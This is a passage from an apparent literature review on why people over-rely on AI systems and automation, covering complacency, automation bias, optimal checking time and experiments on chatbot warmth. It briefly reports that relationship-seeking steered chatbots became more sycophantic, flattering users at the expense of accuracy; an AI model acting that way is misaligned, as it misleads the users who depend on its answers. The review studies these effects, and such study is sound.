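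They made this mistake because they also overrated themselves. People who had seen both sets of results expected 32% of their own forecasts to be close enough, but only about 14% were. On average they still expected the model to do slightly better (37%). Yet across the studies, people who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people underuse good systems, but weaker evidence that people undertrust them in the sense of expecting too little. They also show that better calibration does not always lead to better decisions.

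Wong and colleagues report that clinicians override many medication warnings, partly because frequent and unspecific alerts reduce their trust. Low trust in a system that is usually wrong may be well calibrated, but a clinician who dismisses every alert will also dismiss the few that matter.

People don't usually start out averse to algorithms, however. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, although earlier studies had found that people relied more on friends than on algorithms for book, film and joke recommendations. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more confident in the model than in the human before they saw any forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they haven't seen the algorithms make mistakes. Many chatbot users may be in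 that position, because they rarely find out which answers were wrong.

Working closely with a system may also reduce aversion to it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output slightly. Users of chatbots and coding agents can usually modify the output, so they may tolerate errors more than people who had to accept all of a model's forecasts or none.

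### Belief inertia

Critics of the track-record view can reply that people may not change their minds even when they do see the AI's errors. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each saw 30 AI answers, ten each about grammar, travel planning and images. For each answer, participants decided whether to use the AI, found out whether it had been right, and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Conditions for learning were close to ideal, since participants didn't have to look for the errors themselves. But they left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of the answers.

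Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark, which treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier answers. Suppose someone starts at 90% and is as confident as if they had already seen ten answers. If they then see three right answers and two wrong ones, they should move to (9 + 3) / (10 + 5), or 80%. On average, participants moved about half as far as the benchmark, but when they changed their estimates, they moved almost as far (a ratio of .949).

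Those changes closed about 19% of the gap between the person's previous estimate and the latest result, close to the 0.2 in the illustrative rule. The rule is wrong because people don't update every time.

People's beliefs may change even when their reported estimates don't. As Biswas and colleagues acknowledge, people may round their answers, tire of moving a slider, or not bother to report a small change. Looking only at the estimates that moved also makes people seem more responsive than they are. Still, participants who never changed an estimate were wrong about the AI's accuracy by 29.5 percentage points on average, both at the start of a task and at the end. The others reduced their average error from 30.5 points to 21.1 over ten answers, so feedback helped them but left them far from well calibrated.

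Even a perfectly rational user's trust changes more slowly as experience grows, because each new answer is a smaller share of the evidence. This is sensible as long as the system stays the same. But suppose someone has seen a system get 900 of 1,000 answers right when the provider replaces it, without telling them, with a version that is right only 60% of the time. If they notice every error and give every answer equal weight, then after 100 answers from the new version they will still estimate its accuracy at 87%.

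## The view that routine, not emotion, wears down checking

The routine view holds that people fail to keep checking closely enough to catch every error. Someone who has approved good output all week and has other work waiting looks less closely at the next piece. They can do this without liking the system or thinking it unusually accurate. Researchers call this complacency, or checking a system less than the frequency and seriousness of its errors warrant. A related habit, automation bias, is relying on an automated aid's prompts instead of watching and checking for oneself.

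If this view is right, an impersonal system could produce as much overreliance as a friendly one, and telling people its true error rate might not help much. Most of the evidence comes from control rooms and simulated cockpits, where people had long or busy sessions with a machine but no relationship with it.

### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that companies automate a process because a computer controls it better than an operator can, and then ask the operator to make sure the computer is working. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators monitor equipment badly once it has worked acceptably for a long time.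 Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy out readings without taking them in.

Operators may also be unable to tell whether the computer is right, because it can weigh more factors than they can, and faster. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Someone reviewing a long program written by an AI agent has much the same problem.

Some remedies make the problem worse. Inserting artificial faults would give operators something to find, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the usual ways of helping operators, through training, procedures and design, can also add to the problem they are meant to solve.

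Bainbridge drew on other people's research and on experience of industrial plants. One of the paper's cases shows that boring work can also lead people to take over from a machine instead of neglecting it. Operators at an automated plant switched the process to manual control during the night shift when no managers were present.

### The 1993 flight-simulation experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand for four 30-minute sessions while an automated routine watched the gauges for faults. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described an experiment on 24 adults with the same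 design and probably the same data.

In each ten-minute block, 16 faults pushed a gauge out of range. Normally the automation lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the gauge and press a key. If the participant missed the fault, it went away after ten seconds, so they might never find out.

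For one group, the automation's reliability was constant, with half the group getting automation that caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block and the other half getting automation that caught 9. For another group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Reliability therefore averaged about 72% in both groups and differed only in how steady it was. The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also asked them to focus on steering and fuel.

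In the first block, the two groups caught similar shares of the automation's failures. After the fourth block, the variable-reliability group was catching more than 80% of them, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the automation off. The constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable-reliability group, although both groups had been good at spotting faults by hand before the experiment.

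Within the constant-reliability group, people did about equally badly whether the automation missed two faults per block or seven. This is a problem for the track-record view, because people should have supervised a system much more closely when it missed nearly half the faults. It also suggests that consistency matters more than the level of reliability, although so few people experienced each level that the researchers could have missed a real difference.

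The 1992 report explained the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people form a mindset when they first encounter a device and it hardens each time they encounter it again in the same way. Routine, repetition, and a very heavy or very light workload encourage this. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* later reproduced both the decline in monitoring and the benefit of variable reliability in a simple neural network. The network had nothing resembling affection for the machine, so ordinary learning could be enough to produce the effect, though people may not learn the same way.

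Routine had this effect only when people were busy with other tasks. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. This is consistent with Bainbridge, because people can watch effectively for up to half an hour and no session lasted longer than that.

In a simulated drone-surveillance mission, Wohleber et al. (2019) found that participants relied on the automation less as time went on. Their accuracy on the more demanding task also fell, especially when the automation was unreliable. Performance can therefore decline over a long session even when reliance on automation does not grow.

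### Errors of omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students steered, watched gauges and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

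An omission error is failing to respond to an event because the aid did not announce it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid despite having better information. Students with the aid made an average of 3.92 out of six possible commission errors, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

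They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they thought it was about 81% reliable at announcing events and 82% reliable in its instructions, when it was 94% reliable at both. People can therefore over-rely on an aid without overtrusting it, which is the most important claim of the routine view.

Trust still mattered. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to follow fewer of them. The correlation was −.44, although Skitka's discussion describes the relationship the other way round. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

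Skitka found that students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.68, so the aid improved overall performance even though students relied on it too much. The 1999 abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

### Attention, expertise and instructions

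Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought these two lines of research together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, arguing that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. When several tasks compete, people shift their attention from the automated one to those they have to do by hand. Time pressure should make this worse by leaving less attention to spare.

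They conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. If so, an experienced engineer who approves an AI agent's permission prompts between other tasks gets little protection from knowing the work well.

Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results of Skitka's second experiment, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs, were slightly more hopeful. Ordering students to verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one or adding a second crew member. But students who learned about the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, though they missed just as many events that the aid hadn't reported.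 An explanation based on attention fits this pattern well, because people who have been warned can doubt an instruction in front of them but still don't know when to look for something the aid hasn't reported.

### When checking less is reasonable

Alberdi et al. (2009) object that researchers often blame complacency for what may be complicated decisions under uncertainty. If errors are rare and checking is slow, a sensible person checks less. We can't call that person complacent without knowing how much checking would have been worthwhile.

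Engineers have long studied this problem. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, worked out how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies similar reasoning to drafts written by AI. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes *k* minutes on average, and the chance of missing it falls exponentially with the time spent looking. Repairing an error found in time takes *R* minutes, while an error that escapes takes up *c* minutes later.

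Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. At the start, the expected saving per minute is the error rate multiplied by (*c* − *R*) / *k*. As checking continues without finding anything, the saving shrinks, and the user should stop when it reaches one minute. This gives two formulas:

threshold error rate = *k* / (*c* − *R*)

best checking time = *k* × ln(error rate / threshold error rate)

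Below the threshold, the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so the threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to four users, who each check for as long as their belief about the error rate justifies.

| Actual error rate | Error rate the user believes | Minutes spent checking | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
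| 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 8.5% |

A user who cuts checking from 12 minutes to four because the error rate has fallen from 10% to 2% is not complacent, and lets through no more errors than before. At an error rate of 0.5%, it is reasonable even to stop checking. But the user in the bottom row lets through ten times as many errors as a calibrated user of the same system, and loses 33.5 minutes per draft once the time spent fixing them later is included.

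Lijo tested a similar case on AI reviewers. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. So a false belief about the error rate can reduce checking without fatigue or fondness, at least in an AI reviewer.

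Overtrust explains the bottom row, and correcting the user's belief would fix it. The routine view is about a busy user who knows that the error rate is 10% but still gives each draft less than a minute. This user would let through just as many errors as one who overtrusts the AI, and repeating the error rate to them wouldn't help.

The right amount of checking also depends on the stakes. If a missed error were ten times as harmful, the user of the system with a 2% error rate should check for about 16 minutes instead of four. An amount of checking that is sensible for routine emails can therefore be too little for a medical question, even if the system is equally accurate at both. The exact times depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, but believing that errors are rarer never justifies more checking, whatever the assumption.

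By this standard, the 1992 report does not fully establish complacency. Missed faults corrected themselves and carried no stated penalty, and the researchers had asked people to focus on other tasks, so nobody can say how many faults were worth catching. But people in the variable-reliability group caught many more failures without doing measurably worse at steering or managing fuel, so the others could probably have checked more with little harm to those tasks.

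Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation and compared it with data from earlier research. People using constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, but they improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency. Perhaps people begin with a poor strategy and slowly learn a better one. However, *Supervisory sampling and control* found that people who were charged for each look at a process consistently departed from the optimal strategy in several ways, so they do not simply calculate the best rate of checking.

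Users also need to know the error rate before they can justify checking less. Lijo calculates that a user would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. *The Verification Tax* (2026) similarly proves that AI models' stated confidence becomes harder to audit as errors become rarer. Because a system's accuracy can change without warning, even a user with good reason to check less should keep spot-checking.

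### What the three views predict

The closeness and routine views both predict that overreliance grows with hours of collaboration, so counting accepted errors cannot distinguish them without also measuring trust. A rise in a supervisor's approval rate is also ambiguous, because the system may have improved. The predictions below assume that the system's accuracy stays constant.

| What changes | Closeness | Track record | Routine |
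|---|---|---|---|
| The system becomes warmer | Trust rises, and users accept more wrong answers | Little changes once users have seen its results | Little changes |
| Users spend more hours with it | Trust rises above performance as the bond grows | Trust moves towards performance, if errors come to light | Checking declines, even if trust does not rise |
| The stakes rise | Liking distorts judgment less, if people think harder about important decisions | Trust stays the same, but users check more because errors cost more | Checking increases too little, especially when users are busy |
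| A supervisor builds up a record of approvals | Approvals of wrong output increase as the supervisor grows fonder of the system | Approvals fall after visible errors and recover after successes | Approvals become quicker and catch fewer errors, however the supervisor feels |

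## Do warmth and closeness make people accept wrong answers?

If the closeness view is right, making a chatbot warmer without changing anything else should lead people to accept more of its wrong answers. To test this properly, researchers need to control the chatbot's manner, know which of its answers are wrong, and record what people do with those answers. Most experiments do only one or two of these.

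### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the longest of these experiments, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adding a "steering vector" to its internal calculations. Turning the vector up made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, while turning it down made the model cold and formal. The steered model barely changed when users asked it to. Written instructions can have similar effects, but users can often talk a model out of them.

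Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and randomized whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

The table shows average differences over the four weeks, on scales from 0 to 100.

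| What participants reported | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Personal topics minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |

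The relationship-seeking versions made people feel much better understood, and were rated 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. But people did not find them more helpful, and the difference in reliance was small and only just statistically significant. Bickmore and Picard found much the same with Laura, the exercise adviser. Kirk and colleagues compared friendly versions with deliberately cold ones, so the difference between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one may be even smaller.

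The reliance score combines two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. A lonely person could agree strongly with the first without taking any advice. The score also doesn't distinguish acting on good advice from acting on bad advice, because nobody checked whether the advice was accurate.

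The quality of the advice may have differed between versions. Within the range that participants used, steering mostly left the model's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding within 2% to 5% of normal. But the more relationship-seeking the model was, the more sycophantic it became, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. A friendly version might therefore have been about as good as a cold one at arithmetic but worse at telling someone they were in the wrong in an argument with their sister. If so, even a small increase in reliance could have done harm, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it did.

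Liking and attachment also changed in different ways over the month. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to four points. People felt less understood as the weeks went on, especially by the relationship-seeking versions. Yet they became sadder about the week's conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster among users of the relationship-seeking versions. Because liking and attachment diverged, it is harder to say what the closeness view predicts for long collaborations. If people overtrust a system because they feel understood by it, their overtrust should have faded during the month, but if attachment is the cause, it should have grown.

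People clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this didn't make it more likeable, engaging or helpful. A shared history may build less rapport than the closeness view assumes, at least when it consists of a few weeks of short conversations.

### Why personal conversations increased reliance

Topic had the larger effect on reliance. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, although they rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful. The gap in reliance widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A proponent of the closeness view could take this as evidence that emotional conversation makes people depend on a system even when they find it less helpful.

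A more mundane explanation is that personal conversations, which covered topics such as health, careers and relationships, contain more advice that people can use. Someone who discusses poor sleep can try a suggestion that night, while someone who hears an argument about UK policy may have nothing to act on for months. The chatbot's job in the political conversations was to argue for one side, not to give advice. The statement about wanting to discuss "problems or decisions" between sessions also suits personal topics better. People could therefore have trusted the chatbot equally in both kinds of conversation but reported more reliance after the personal ones.

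The widening gap is harder to explain this way, because the personal topics were just as practical in the first week as in the last. People may have become more dependent. Or, since they chose their own topics from a menu, they may have chosen more pressing problems as they grew comfortable with the chatbot. The lower helpfulness ratings might mean that some people tried the advice and found it didn't work. A fairer study would compare emotional conversations with equally practical impersonal ones, such as those about household repairs, and score the advice in both.

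### Wrong answers in a friendly tone

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, ran an experiment that meets all three requirements. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers each participant saw were wrong. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and the others had a warm one that gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic. Everyone could also search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

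Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked or on how many questions they got right. But people agreed with the warm chatbot more often than the neutral one when it was wrong (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues estimate that warmth roughly doubled the odds of this, so someone who would have accepted half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. The estimate is very imprecise and is compatible with anything from an 8% increase in the odds to an almost fourfold one.

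People accepted more wrong answers but did not get significantly fewer questions right. One reason is that each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily choose another wrong one. In those cases, warmth would only change which wrong answer they chose. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest fall in accuracy.

Warmth raised the odds of people agreeing with wrong answers by about 105%, which is the effect Yazan and colleagues emphasise. It also raised the odds for right answers by about 93%, although that increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). People therefore probably go along with a friendly chatbot slightly more often whether its answer is right or wrong. The experiment gives little reason to think that warmth makes errors in particular more convincing.

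The harm this does depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that warmth doubles the odds of agreement, so that a user who accepted half of a chatbot's answers now accepts two-thirds of them:

| Chatbot's accuracy | Right answers accepted out of 100 questions, neutral → warm | Wrong answers accepted out of 100 questions, neutral → warm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 → 33 | 25 → 33 |
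| 90% | 45 → 60 | 5 → 7 |

With the more accurate chatbot, the user accepts 15 more right answers and about two more wrong ones. The chatbot's warmth would probably improve that user's decisions, despite the extra errors. The closeness view is right about overreliance in both rows, but warmth does serious damage only when the chatbot is often wrong or its few mistakes have severe consequences.

The effect also does not seem to depend entirely on trust. Yazan and colleagues found that people who reported similar trust in chatbots still agreed more with wrong answers from the warm version. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to believe the chatbot, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. People may have responded to the tone without noticing it, or not thought it worth mentioning.

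Checking depended mainly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to do so. This is better evidence than Pyae's survey, which found almost no relationship between trust and checking, because Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did instead of asking them. But visiting more websites did not make people more accurate, so frequent checking doesn't guarantee that a user will catch a chatbot's errors.

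There are reasons for caution about the main result. The researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves and chose ones that confuse chatbots, and such questions often confuse people too. One asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The answer marked right was 2009, for France, and the answer marked wrong was 2000, for an Estonian law. The researchers acknowledge that sources disagreed about this question more than any other. A person who settled on 2000 after some research had therefore not obviously relied on the chatbot too much. Many people also dropped out when asked to install the browser extension, and those who stayed may be unusual.

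### False health information

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, used answers that were much more clearly wrong. They told 477 participants they were helping test a new AI health assistant, and each participant sent it one question from a prepared list. The assistant always replied with false information, in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, one false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants then rated the assistant's credibility.

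People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation weakens what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A chatbot that converses well doesn't fit this assumption, so people set it aside and become less sceptical.

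This is some of the best evidence that people's social impressions of an AI affect how accurate they think it is, which is the weakest step in the closeness argument. Changing people's beliefs about whether a machine can detect emotions seems to have affected whether they believed ginger cures cancer, though the two are unrelated. Every answer was false, so a higher credibility rating was always a worse judgment, which is not true of most trust ratings.

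Participants in this experiment never saw a true answer, so we can't tell whether the conversational style would have made true answers more believable too, as warmth seems to have done in the search experiment. Rating a claim as more credible also doesn't mean someone would refuse chemotherapy because of it. Participants sent only one question, so they had no time to grow close to the assistant.

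Liao and Sundar also tested whether a verification tool would help. Participants had no tool, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they had to click to check the information before continuing, or a similar button they could choose to click. The icon alone did not lower credibility, which fell only among people who clicked to check. When checking was optional, nearly half did so. Skitka's on-screen "Verify" reminder had no significant effect either.

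People who choose to click may already be suspicious, so the optional button probably looks more effective than it is. The compulsory button avoids this problem. Neither version can show whether checking helps people tell true information from false. A tool that made people doubt every answer would have looked just as successful in this experiment, but it would also make them reject good advice.

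### When warmth did not change decisions

Yazan's team later ran a larger experiment in which warmth did not help the chatbot persuade people. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. They then talked to an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and for some participants it explained its points using their job, studies and hobbies.

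The neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and personal references alone had a similar effect, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. People's decisions did not differ detectably between versions. In each, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Neither warmth nor personal references significantly changed trust.

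Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, or that praise may have made people suspect it of trying to win them over. They didn't test either explanation, but the second fits the earlier finding that flattery can make people suspicious of a computer.

The result counts against the claim that warmth always makes an AI system more influential. It is weaker evidence about overreliance, because the scenario had no correct answer by design, so participants who sided with the assistant were not making a mistake. They also had nothing to lose, and might have been more careful about a flood barrier in their own town.

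*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) also found no general effect on trust. In the study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted for about four minutes with different versions of a chatbot about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name, an informal tone, varied response times, and a warm, empathetic manner. Participants then played a trust game for real rewards, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot.

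People found the humanlike version more human and exchanged more messages with it, but they entrusted it with almost exactly as many points as the most machinelike version. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. Some humanlike features increased the trust that people in Brazil reported, while others reduced it in Japan, but these differences are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

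A trust game comes closer to measuring whether people expect a chatbot to treat them fairly than whether they believe its answers. A warm manner should affect this kind of trust most, and on the closeness view, this trust should rise before judgments of accuracy change. It did not rise, which counts against that view, though four minutes of talk about food may be too little to build much rapport.

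### Liking a chatbot and thinking it capable

Warmth might affect reliance mainly when it makes a system seem more capable. People in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment did not see the humanlike chatbot as more competent or intelligent than the machinelike one, which could explain why they did not trust it more.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied warmth and competence separately. Fifty-eight people, most of them young, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot instructed to show different levels of each quality. Trust was 2.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for the most competent version than for the least competent, but only 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the coldest. Nearly all of the increase from warmth came from the step between minimal and moderate warmth.

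Warmth also made the chatbot seem about 0.4 points more competent. This is a direct, if small, example of liking affecting judgments of ability, but it could also reflect a real difference in the quality of the answers. The researchers did not score the answers, and the instruction to be warm may have changed their content as well as their tone.

Another 57 people used versions of the chatbot that differed in two kinds of empathy. When it seemed better at understanding what the user was thinking, trust rose by about half a point. When it seemed to share the user's feelings, people felt closer to it but did not trust it more. Kadambi and colleagues also had some participants discuss relationships or lifestyle and others discuss biology or American history. In the warmth and competence experiment, people who discussed the personal topics felt closer to the chatbot (2.5 against 1.7 out of seven)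 and thought it more humanlike, but they did not trust it more or find it more competent or useful. Personal conversation can make people feel closer to a chatbot without raising their opinion of its answers, at least over a single session.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, studied a more extreme form of humanising: believing that a chatbot has a mind. They asked 410 Americans how far ChatGPT was capable of consciousness, emotions such as happiness and guilt, and intellectual abilities such as reasoning and memory. Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They then saw an answer supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their own.

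People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said on a questionnaire that they trusted it more in general (a correlation of .25), but they were no more likely to take its advice, and if anything were slightly less likely (−.10). People who credited it with more intelligence took more advice, while those who credited it with more emotion took slightly less.

Similarly, more frequent users of companion apps thought ChatGPT was more conscious but accepted less of its advice. These participants may be the most used to feeling close to an AI system, so the result is hard to reconcile with the closeness view. But ChatGPT was not their companion, and someone might doubt its answers about geography while trusting their own companion's. Colombatto and colleagues also measured people's existing beliefs instead of changing them, so some other difference between frequent and infrequent users could explain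 the pattern.

Their participants did rely heavily on the advice, switching to it 58% of the time when it conflicted with their own answer. The advice was labelled as ChatGPT's but came from earlier participants, and it was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. Switching therefore barely changed their accuracy, which was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after. They relied on the system too much without needing to feel close to it. Being told that an answer came from ChatGPT seems to have been enough, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it had no comparison group who knew the true source.

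### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Contact with the AI | What the researchers measured | Were any answers known to be wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Every weekday for four weeks | Self-reported reliance | Not scored | 2.7 points higher out of 100 with relationship-seeking versions |
| Yazan and colleagues (web search) | Six questions | Agreement with the chatbot | Half | Odds of accepting a wrong answer about twice as high with warmth |
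| Liao and Sundar | One question | Perceived credibility | All | Higher with a conversational style |
| Yazan and colleagues (flood barrier) | One conversation | Change of decision | No correct answer existed | No detectable effect of warmth |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | About four minutes | Points entrusted in a game | None tested | No overall effect of humanlike design |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 40 questions | Switching to the advice | About 38% | No increase with belief in consciousness |
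| Kadambi and colleagues | 18 exchanges | Trust rating | Not scored | 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale with warmth |

Only some of the results fit the simplest explanation for the disagreement, which is that warmth changes what people say but not what they do. Colombatto and colleagues' results fit it well, as do the earlier experiments on attractive or humanlike agents. The search experiment does not, because warmth changed people's final answers even among those who reported similar trust. The flood experiment does not fit either, because warmth changed what people said in the opposite direction, making them less persuaded.

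Whether an experiment included wrong answers matters more. Only two experiments varied the chatbot's manner and included answers known to be wrong. In both, people were more likely to accept or believe those answers when the chatbot was friendlier or more conversational. The flood barrier experiment and those by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues included no answers known to be wrong, so they could not have found overreliance even if warmth had caused it. They are still evidence against a general increase in trust or influence, but weaker evidence against the closeness view than their size suggests. Colombatto and colleagues did include wrong advice, but they counted how often people switched to any advice, right or wrong, and did not vary the chatbot's manner.

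The difficulty of the questions may also matter. Sources conflicted on the search questions, and few people could answer the health questions from their own knowledge. When people can't easily judge an answer, they may rely on the chatbot's manner instead. Programmers have less need to do this because they can see whether their code runs or crashes. But participants in the flood experiment also knew nothing about the subject, and warmth did not affect their decisions. Perhaps they could consider the assistant's arguments, whereas people who want to know which country has more plant species need a fact and have to decide which source to believe.

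The comparison group also affects the result. Modern chatbots are friendly by default, and participants in both of Yazan's experiments rated even the neutral versions as fairly warm (4.8 and 4.5 out of seven), so the experiments compared a warm chatbot with a warmer one. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, the effect of warmth on trust levelled off after a moderate amount. Ordinary chatbots may therefore already be warm enough to produce most of the effect, which comparisons like Yazan's would miss.

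Closeness seems most likely to distort judgment on personal topics, but nobody tested wrong answers on those topics. The search questions were impersonal. The health claims concerned serious illness, but participants chose them from a list and may have had no personal interest in them. Kirk and colleagues' participants did discuss their own lives, but nobody checked the advice they received.

The two experiments that found an effect on wrong answers also didn't test long contact. One lasted for one question and the other for six, so they are evidence about a friendly manner rather than a bond, and their results may not carry over to a long collaboration. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendly versions lost nearly two-thirds of their advantage in engagement within 20 sessions, while attachment grew over the same month. The effect on wrong answers could therefore shrink over time if it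 comes from the chatbot's charm, or grow if it comes from attachment.

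## Does longer experience correct trust or inflate it?

Someone who has used an AI system for months has had time to grow fond of it and to learn its faults. To find out which matters more, researchers would have to follow people as they repeatedly use a system of known accuracy. Most studies of repeated use measure only how much people say they trust the system, which cannot show whether that trust became more accurate.

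### Advisors that are always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which they controlled the AI's accuracy. Participants first answered 30 hard questions with two options each, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. For example, they had to say which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

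Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor by text, for up to five minutes per question. The advisor built up a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Only some participants got outcome feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

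The fifth question differed between experiments. In the first two, participants felt very unsure about it, and the advisor was right about half the time. In the third, participants had answered it correctly and were 95% sure on average, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. In the fourth, participants were again confident, but only half of them were right. The table shows how many switched to the AI advisor's answer after a conversation.

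| Experiment | Outcome feedback | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had been right half the time | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (participants unsure) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (participants unsure) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
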